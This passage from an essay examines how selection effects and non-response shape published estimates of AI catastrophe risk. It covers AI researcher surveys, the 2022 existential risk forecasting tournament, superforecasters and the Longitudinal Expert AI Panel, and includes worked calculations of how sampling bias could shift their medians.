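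Hinton and Bengio's sincerity does not make them right, and their personal sacrifice was limited. Hinton was 75 and near the end of his career, and his warnings brought him a large new audience. Bengio now has a reputation in AI safety to protect, but he gained it after he changed his mind, so it cannot explain the change.

Selection can also affect which changes of mind become famous. Suppose that, of 1,000 senior AI researchers, 50 become much more worried over a decade and 50 become much less worried. Newspapers will report on some of the first 50 but none of the second, because an inventor who fears his invention is a better story than a researcher who stops worrying and goes on with his work. Readers would then hear only about researchers who became more worried, although just as many became less worried.

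One can avoid this selection effect by fixing the list of people before looking at what they believe. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. All three had similar expertise and saw the same advances. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, while LeCun thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. That is some evidence that knowledge can produce concern, but three people are too few to support much, and LeCun's career at Meta gave him a stake of his own.

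Hinton reported learning mainly that AI was progressing faster than he had expected. Many people who give low probabilities of catastrophe have seen the same progress, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also expected very powerful AI this century. His change of mind is therefore better evidence that very powerful AI may arrive soon than that it will be hard to control.

### People who study the arguments and reject them

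Researchers who reject the case for concern seldom write about it, so nobody knows how many informed sceptics the published record leaves out. A researcher who has written nothing about AI risk may have studied the arguments and rejected them, or may never have come across them. Field's results suggest that the second case is common, since a third of the respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. Counting every silent researcher as an informed sceptic would therefore be as misleading as ignoring them all.

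The eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are a rare example of people who studied the case for concern, rejected it and left a detailed record. They did this because the institute paid them by the hour and asked them to write down their reasoning. Otherwise, most of them would probably have had no reason to spend 80 hours on a danger they gave a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Field's survey also included a few people who knew the concept of instrumental convergence but disagreed with what safety researchers usually infer from it. Among respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. That is about seven people if everyone answered both questions. Field did not ask them why they disagreed.

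## Whether surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem

A survey can avoid selecting people for their views on AI risk by inviting everyone who publishes at the leading AI conferences. Authors qualify by having a paper accepted, usually on a topic unrelated to catastrophe, so the survey invites researchers who dismiss the risk as well as those who worry about it.

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it could invite. Using author lists as the frame avoids selection by recognition, one of the four points of selection, because no organiser decides whose opinion on the risk is worth hearing. It doesn't correct for selection at entry or leaving, since people who expected AI to end badly may have avoided the field or quit it. Selection can also occur when people ignore the invitation.

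The main surveys of AI researchers all took place before 2025. Their results are no longer current, because they predate the systems that set off the 2026 dispute, but they still show how well the method works.

### Early signs that the frame matters

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports how four groups answered the same questions in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that AI would one day be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

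| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

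The average over all respondents was 18%, but it depended heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited and 42% of those who replied. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the average to about 12%.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the two higher estimates, so those attendees knew who was asking. The philosophy conference had attracted many critics of bold claims about AI, so its 18% estimate is surprising, but half of its attendees did not answer. One of its keynote speakers, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his attacks on AI research, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

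To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. The three who did gave forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive that showed no sign that sceptics had avoided the survey, but the 25 who still did not reply were presumably the most reluctant to take part.

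The choice of conference also affects forecasts of AI progress. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached random attendees in the summer of 2018 at two large mainstream conferences in Stockholm and at a meeting on human-level AI in Prague, which included the annual AGI conference. They asked how many years it would be until AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people do for pay.

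After adjustment for occupation, region and gender, attendees of the Prague meeting expected four of the five scenarios to arrive in roughly half the time that other respondents did, and they gave narrower ranges. For the nearest scenario, in which AI can do half of all tasks, the difference in timing was smaller and statistically weaker. Only 45 people from Prague completed the survey, and none of the questions concerned catastrophe. Still, selection would produce this pattern, since people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to travel to a conference about it.

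Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the groups Bostrom had relied on. In 2016 he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are distinguished researchers chosen by the association, and asked when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% chose either "more than 25 years" or "never". He published the result as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked about timing, not risk. Someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still worry about it. The AAAI fellows were arguably a better group to poll than Bostrom's, but their answers about timing could not support the claim in Etzioni's title.

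### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016 with authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It surveyed authors from the same conferences in 2022, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

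Authors from the two original conferences and those from the newly added venues differed by only about three months on when AI would outperform people at every task. Which mainstream venues a survey samples therefore seems to matter much less than whether it samples a mainstream conference or one devoted to human-level AI.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list still left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Many researchers at those conferences are more concerned with present-day harms, so including them might have lowered the estimates of extinction risk. The sampling frame also excludes engineers at frontier AI companies who don't publish.

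Respondents disagreed a great deal, which the median of 5% does not show. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question. The lowest share came from a question that listed extinction among several possible long-run effects of AI, and the highest from the question about human inability to control AI.

These respondents do not appear to be mostly activists, since 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of them how much people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

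Surveys that use the same sampling frame do not always get the same result. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the long-run question. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in that survey, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The fourth survey, from December 2024, found a median of 10% on the general extinction question, as Portfolio reported when the results came out in September 2026. But 1,489 people answered one of the extinction questions, down from 2,637 in 2023. AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of non-respondents, so probably no more than about 7% of those invited answered these questions. The higher median could reflect alarm at another year of progress or a change in who replied, and the published medians alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

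### Are the questions loaded?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He also pointed out that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

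The survey's own results provide a check on Dietterich's complaint about the assumption. The mean estimate was 9% for extremely bad outcomes on the question that told respondents to assume such machines would exist, and 16.2% on the general extinction question, which made no such assumption. Both medians were 5%. If the assumption had inflated the estimates, the first mean should have been higher.

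His broader charge, that the survey's focus encourages worry, has more support. In the question with the lower mean, people divided 100% among five outcomes, most of them harmless or good. The extinction question mentioned none of these better outcomes. This may have led some people to give extinction a higher probability, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which could explain part of the difference.

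In an October 2025 reply to its critics, AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question about extinction. It partly agrees with van Erven's point, accepting that nobody knows exactly what respondents had in mind and saying that some of their written comments described outcomes other than extinction. The answers therefore do not fully support headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

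### Drop-out and non-response

Dietterich's refusal raises the problem of non-response bias, which is separate from the problem of wording. Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If people who consider the risk absurd tend to refuse, the average risk estimate among those who answer will be too high. Drop-out, in which people start the survey but don't finish it, is another problem.

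AI Impacts has a strong defence against the charge of drop-out, but its defence against non-response is weaker:

| Point in the reply | Bears on drop-out? | Bears on non-response? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of people who answered anything reached the end | Yes | No, except indirectly |
| On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it | Yes | No |
| The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" | No | Yes, but people could learn more from its links or by opening the survey |
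| Respondents received $50, after an announcement and at least four reminders | No | Yes, by raising the response rate, though only to 15% |
| Respondents and non-respondents had fairly similar backgrounds | No | Only for visible traits, not for beliefs |
| People who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% | No | It shows that enthusiasts did not cause the result, but not that sceptics took part |

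The case against drop-out bias in the 2023 survey is convincing. AI Impacts calculates that even if the people who left early or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%.

Drop-out may have mattered more in 2022. Only 73% of respondents finished that year's survey, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run effects. Of those 559, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. In 2023, when 97% of respondents answered the question, the share was 38%. If everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the share among all 738 would have been 36%. Drop-out could therefore explain all of the apparent fall in concern, although the venues also changed and some researchers may have become more optimistic.

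The 95% figure also leaves out 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts considers the possible bias from this group small, because they could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned extinction. But their absence could still affect the median. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, that share would fall to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. Many of them were probably busy, so the real effect should be smaller.

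AI Impacts argues that low drop-out also suggests few people refused because of the topic, since anyone hostile enough to refuse would have quit on seeing the questions. This is reasonable up to a point, but the most hostile may have been among the 492, and a person halfway through a 16-minute survey that pays $50 has a good reason to finish it.

### What the checks on non-respondents show

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this probably had little effect on the median, because industry and academia had the same median. People in Asia answered at 84% of the base response rate. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for North America and Europe, so correcting for region would,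 if anything, raise the estimate.

Mitchell also received an invitation but ignored it, as she generally does with requests for extra work from people she doesn't know. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get fewer emails. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations did respond less often, at 69% of the base rate. But 59% of those who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had worked in their area for 20 years or more.

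None of these comparisons shows whether a sceptical professor was less likely to answer than a worried professor of the same age, country and reputation. Reweighting by background can correct only for differences in belief that are correlated with background.

AI Impacts tried to test whether its name attracted respondents who were worried about AI. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and response rates were similar. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says this was not a careful experiment. The logos could also have changed who responded without changing the response rate, if a safety organisation's logo attracted some worried people and put off as many sceptics.

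The result for people who had thought little about the subject is better evidence. They had discussed the social effects of superhuman AI a few times at most, so worry about extinction is unlikely to be why they answered. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so safety researchers cannot have made up most of the sample. But researchers who had thought little about the subject because it seemed silly could still have closed the survey when they saw its topic, which would leave the low-interest group missing sceptics too.

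### How far non-response could move the result

Call a respondent "concerned" if they give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Let c be the share of respondents who are concerned, and let r be how many times as likely concerned people are to answer as everyone else. The share of concerned people among all those invited is then

true share = (c/r) / (c/r + 1 − c).

About 40% of respondents were concerned, towards the lower end of the range across the different wordings. With c = 40% and an overall response rate of 15%, the formula gives these results:

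| Concerned people answer | Response rate among the concerned | Response rate among everyone else | True share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third as often | 9% | 27% | 67% |
| Two-thirds as often | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Equally often | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 times as often | 20% | 13% | 31% |
| 3 times as often | 33% | 11% | 18% |

The share could be as low as 18% only if a third of concerned researchers answered the email, compared with a ninth of the rest. That seems unlikely, since the email mentioned only the future of AI progress. A ratio of 1.5 is easier to believe, because response rates differed by about that much between groups with different backgrounds.

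A smaller difference in response rates could change the median. Since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the true median would be below 5% if such people were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as others. Response rates of 17% for them and 13% for others would nearly be enough. How far below 5% the median would fall depends on how many people gave answers just under 5%.

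The entry model gives a rough estimate of the shift. Suppose a person's chance of answering is proportional to the fourth root of the odds they assign to catastrophe, so that someone who puts the risk at 10% is 1.8 times as likely to answer as someone who puts it at 1%. With the same spread of opinion as before, a median of 5% among respondents then corresponds to a median of about 3% among everyone invited.

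Non-response could explain the gap between the survey median and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction only if researchers who put the risk at 10% were about 16 times as likely to answer as those who put it at 1%. To explain the gap between the median and the safety leaders' 25%, researchers who put the risk at 1% would have to be about seven times as likely to answer as those who put it at 10%. These comparisons are loose because the groups answered different questions, but non-response alone is a poor explanation for gaps that large.

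In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken its survey. Twelve answered, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace writes that, based on this tiny poll, such opinions could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. If they did, and all those people would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%. The median would still be at least 5%, but twelve answers are too few to show that the 10% figure is right.

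Readers can infer very little about the whole field from the survey without assuming something about the people who didn't answer. If 40% of the 15% who answered were concerned, they make up 6% of everyone invited. The other 85% could all be unconcerned or all be concerned, so the true share of concerned researchers could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

A larger survey with a lower response rate has even wider bounds. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a summer 2024 University College London poll of 4,260 AI researchers, over 50% more than Grace and colleagues surveyed. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, the poll's response rate was 4%. If 40% of respondents held some opinion, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Under Meng's formula, collecting more answers does not fix selection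 in who gives them.

The survey still provides a useful lower bound. In 2023, about 1,560 published AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, a count that would stand even if every non-respondent considered the risk negligible. AI Impacts says that one purpose of the survey is to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The response rate hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for the claim that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more.

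A better test, suggested by AI Impacts, is to offer some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. If an organiser chose those people at random, the larger payment would make them more likely to answer without affecting their beliefs. Heckman's correction needs a variable of this kind, and researchers can create one much more easily in a survey than in people's careers. If the better-paid group were less worried, that would suggest that the people who usually ignore the invitation are less worried too.

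### People who decline to estimate

Survey medians leave out people who respond but refuse to give a number, as one group did in the Svenska Dagbladet poll that Omni summarised.

Leaving out researchers who decline to give a number can change a survey's main result. If a newspaper asks 50 researchers how likely AI is to kill everyone, and 20 say 20%, 15 say 1%, and 15 say that nobody can know, the median of the 35 numbers is 20%, although only two-fifths of the researchers gave a figure that high. Counting the refusals as zero would also be wrong, since someone who says that nobody can know is not claiming that it won't happen. The newspaper could avoid both mistakes by reporting the refusals next to the median.

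The 2023 AI Impacts survey had the opposite problem. Respondents apparently could not skip the question about long-run effects and continue, so everyone who saw it answered. Someone who considered the probabilities unknowable had to invent five numbers that added up to 100% or abandon the survey. Some of the 5% answers may therefore be placeholders rather than estimates.

AI Impacts has considered the related worry that respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. It replies that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%. That is a good answer for respondents who have a very low estimate in mind, but it doesn't apply to those who have no estimate.

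Forecasts of when AI will arrive exclude some respondents in a similar way. When Müller and Bostrom asked by what year high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and the published averages leave them out. Grace and colleagues kept such people in their forecasts by treating "never" as 100 million years, but "I don't know" can't be replaced with a number in the same way.

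### Whether building AI is expertise on catastrophe

Even a survey that everyone answered would show only what AI researchers believe. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and say they may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI's future. Field found that most AI experts are unfamiliar with basic AI safety concepts, which suggests that many also lack some of the relevant technical knowledge.

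There are signs that AI researchers are poor forecasters even on their own subject. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the 50% point for every occupation at 2116, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Their answers about tasks also depended on the format of the question. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

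Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar problem with short-range questions. They asked for the probability of four AI milestones that could plausibly occur within three years, such as the arrival of highly automated cars by the end of 2019. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%, although certainty about events like these is almost never justified without inside information.

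Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be accurate if some are too high and others too low. But when a change in a question's wording moves the average by decades, many respondents share the same error, and adding more respondents would not remove it.

A catastrophe also depends on more than how AI works. Someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, that system has to pursue harmful goals or help a person who does, safeguards and governments have to fail, and the damage has to reach most of humanity. AI researchers know more than others about the first two steps, but they have no obvious advantage in judging how armies, regulators or hospitals would respond.

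Two researchers might both put the chance of powerful AI this century at 50% and the chance that it then tries to do serious harm at 20%, which makes the chance of a dangerous attempt 10%. If one thinks such an attempt would succeed half the time and the other thinks it would succeed one time in twenty, their estimates of catastrophe are 5% and 0.5%, a tenfold gap without any disagreement about AI itself. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration held a view close to the second researcher's, since they accepted that AI would become very capable but thought that killing everyone would be very hard.

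Technical knowledge remains useful. If safeguards for very capable AI have a flaw that only specialists can see, an expert on government who doesn't know about the flaw will trust the safeguards too much. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they are familiar with the technology and the pace of its progress.

The 2022 tournament allows a rough comparison with experts on other dangers. Grace and colleagues report that specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 3%. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Knowing how AI works apparently did not lead the AI specialists to a very different answer, although experts on nuclear war and pandemics have also chosen to spend their careers on catastrophes.

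## Whether outside forecasters and mixed panels are neutral

Superforecasters earned the title by predicting events such as elections and wars more accurately than other people, not because of their views on AI. That makes them obvious candidates for a neutral pool, whose members know enough to judge the risk, have no stake in the answer and did not join because of what they believed about it. Panels that mix several kinds of expert are another candidate, since a bias among engineers might offset an opposite bias among policy researchers. Governments and the United Nations have also appointed panels, with rules meant to keep the members independent.

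### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and 15 studied long-run dangers to humanity in general.

To find experts for its tournament on existential risk, the institute wrote to organisations working on the subject, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people volunteered. Two analysts reviewed their publications and work histories, and the institute offered places to those with the most expertise. The experts who took part had therefore heard about the tournament, wanted to spend months on it, and had records that the analysts considered relevant.

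The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then merged the two kinds of team. Finally, each merged team read another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts again. The teams competed for money, and the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone to the same good predictions (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*). Since nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

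The two groups' forecasts did not converge. At the end, the AI experts' median forecast was still a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about dangers other than AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Specialists in nuclear risk gave extinction from nuclear war a 0.55% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. That is close to the eightfold gap for extinction from AI, so an explanation that applies only to AI researchers would miss much of the disagreement. People who study a danger may have chosen it because it worried them, or they may know things that outsiders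 don't. Superforecasters may also give low probabilities to extreme outcomes of every kind.

In the tournament's report, by Karger and colleagues, specialists in nuclear and biological risks put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, not far below the AI experts' 3%. In log-odds, the superforecasters were 2.1 units below the AI experts and 1.7 units below these other specialists. About four-fifths of the gap therefore separates superforecasters from experts who do not specialise in AI, though the groups were too small for that fraction to be precise. Technical knowledge of AI is a poor explanation for that part of the gap, although the other specialists may have picked up some of it from colleagues. A more likely explanation is something that the tournament's experts had in common.

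About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference in attendance could matter. Suppose that people who had attended a meetup gave log-odds that were higher by an amount d, and that the two groups were otherwise alike. The gap between the groups' average log-odds would then be

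(0.42 − 0.09) × d = 0.33d.

If attendees' odds were typically 9.5 times other people's, d would be 2.25 and attendance would account for 0.74 of the 2.1-unit gap, or about a third. Attendance could account for the whole gap only if attendees' odds were more than 500 times as high. However, the 42% covers all 80 experts, and the share among the AI specialists may have been larger. If all of them had attended, a tenfold difference in odds would be enough to account for the whole gap.

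A reader of the results suggested that the tournament had selected experts for openness to unusual ideas. Superforecasters already enter forecasting tournaments in their spare time, but joining one for several months is an odd choice for a biologist or an AI researcher. Experts willing to do so may also be more willing to believe that AI could kill everyone this century. The reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which might mean that many experts had second thoughts about a strange commitment, though they may just have been busy. The institute could test part of this idea by comparing the early forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed, but that would not show what people who never volunteered believed.

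Participants gave several reasons why so few of them changed their minds. Many were tired by the time superforecasters and experts met, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forum. One participant thought written comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated disagreements, and another suspected that dividing people into two camps had made both sides stubborn. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 gave a smaller group more time and direct conversation, but it also barely narrowed the gap.

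The organisers' explanation is that people look for evidence that supports their beliefs when no outcome will come soon enough to prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants would be. People who mostly discuss AI with colleagues who share their concern could easily make that mistake.

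### How superforecasters earn the title

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest qualified later through their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Neither route selects people for fear of AI or enthusiasm for it.

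Selecting forecasters for accuracy can also select for a way of thinking. On short-range political questions, a good forecaster usually starts from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) and adjusts it for the details of the case. To estimate whether a president will lose office within a year, a forecaster can count how many past presidents did. No such count exists for AI that surpasses humans at everything. A forecaster who starts from the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity would get a very different answer from one who starts from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

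Forecasting tournaments can also reward people for expecting nothing dramatic when nothing dramatic happens. Suppose a tournament asks about 40 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 3%. One forecaster says 3% every time and another says 0.4%. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The lower the score, the better. The chance that none of the 40 events happens is

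0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 30%.

In that case, the second forecaster wins despite giving estimates that were all more than seven times too low. A single event would reverse the result, so the first forecaster would do better over many tournaments.

Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of the original tournament, so luck cannot explain most of their success. But they answered the same sort of question throughout those years, and they may be less accurate when change is much faster.

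In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts with outcomes on 38 near-term questions and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that participants' accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

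Success at short-range forecasting therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. It also does not show that the experts are right, because accuracy over three years may have little to do with accuracy over eighty.

Other forecasters with strong records also disagree with the typical superforecaster. A reader of the tournament's results pointed out that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting website Metaculus had both done well in a separate contest and gave higher estimates of AI risk. The reader admitted that these were a few hand-picked examples and that the forecasters had ties to communities that worry about AI. Still, a panel recruited for accuracy can give a higher or lower estimate depending on which contest the organiser uses to select forecasters.

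Superforecasters do well on two of the three conditions for neutrality. Few have careers that depend on the answer, and they qualified as superforecasters for reasons unrelated to AI, although those who joined a 2022 tournament on existential risk chose to enter it. They are weaker on the third condition, knowledge of the subject. Many can learn a subject quickly, but those in the tournament had only a few months to answer questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI.

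### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. Its first three rounds included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

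Murphy and colleagues tried to find the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They chose computer scientists using citation counts and reviewers' ratings of conference papers. They found industry staff through the credits of leading AI models and the employee lists of heavily funded companies, and policy specialists through think tanks that work on AI. The economists came from lists of highly cited authors, conferences on AI and a standing panel of prominent US economists.

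These methods select for belief to different degrees. A computer scientist can collect thousands of citations without having any opinion about catastrophe, and members of the standing economics panel work on many subjects. But a person who takes a job in AI policy probably already thinks that AI will matter a great deal, though they may not fear it. The policy specialists' employers include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology.

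Policymakers also tend to consult people who have already spoken up, so a panel that copies their choices is affected by the second of the four points of selection, at which organisers and journalists decide who counts as an expert.

Most of the people the institute looked for did not take part:

| Group in which the institute found them | People on its lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
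| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The numbers add up to fewer than 339 because some experts joined in other ways, for example on a colleague's recommendation. About 7% of the people on the lists took part, half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A monthly survey is a much larger commitment, although the institute offered experts $2,000 a year. By contrast, 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited took part, for half the pay. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the experts.

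Murphy and colleagues measured some differences between the people they invited and those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Invitees with ties to effective altruism were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to respond as those without, and employees of leading laboratories were about 0.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees.

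The definition of a tie was deliberately broad. It included people who worked on AI safety and people whose employers had received money from the movement, whatever they thought of it.

To correct for these differences, the institute gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. It also gives each of the four types of expert a quarter of the total weight. After this adjustment, people with ties to effective altruism count for 12% of the expert sample and employees of leading laboratories for 16%, both close to their shares of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that the adjustment made little difference to results in the first three rounds, which covered AI's progress, its use in science and its effects on society.

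Including more people with ties to effective altruism might not change estimates of catastrophe much. If they typically gave odds 9.5 times as high as others, doubling their share from 14% to 28% would raise the average log-odds by 0.14 × ln 9.5, or about 0.3. An estimate of 10% would become 13%. That error is noticeable but small compared with the gaps between the estimates of safety leaders, AI researchers and superforecasters.

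As with the AI Impacts survey, weighting cannot correct for selection among people with the same recorded characteristics. For example, if two economists have similar backgrounds, only the one who takes AI seriously may accept the invitation.

The institute sensibly asked each expert to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This could bring in people whom the expert's friends would not have suggested, though those people still had to accept the invitation.

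The panel's funding raises a concern about its neutrality. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety non-profits, and a donor named Craig Falls paid for the research. There is no sign that they influenced the answers, and anyone will eventually be able to check many of the forecasts against what happened, but forecasts about catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful.

Some members have a more direct stake, since twenty of the industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Including economists and academics reduces the influence of those twenty respondents on the median, but it doesn't make the twenty neutral. Mixing groups also doesn't help if they are all biased in the same direction.

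In the first three rounds, the four types of expert gave similar forecasts of AI progress, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. The typical expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Economists have less of a professional stake in rapid progress than engineers, so their agreement is some evidence that the computer scientists were not strongly selected for believing in rapid progress. But many of the economists specialise in technology, and economists who think AI will amount to little were probably less likely to sign up, which weakens this evidence.

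The panel made its main forecasts of catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. These are the experts' medians:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The assumed speed of progress changes the estimate about twelvefold for 2030 and fivefold for the later dates. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists both said that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about what would happen after a serious accident, and some expected governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

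A single estimate requires probabilities for the two scenarios and for the moderate one between them. In the panel's first round, the experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If moderate progress were as safe as slow progress, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 4%.

If it were as dangerous as rapid progress, the answer would be about 8%. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' 2022 estimates.

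This calculation is crude because it combines medians with averages, and because the scenario question asked experts to predict how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had presented such predictions.

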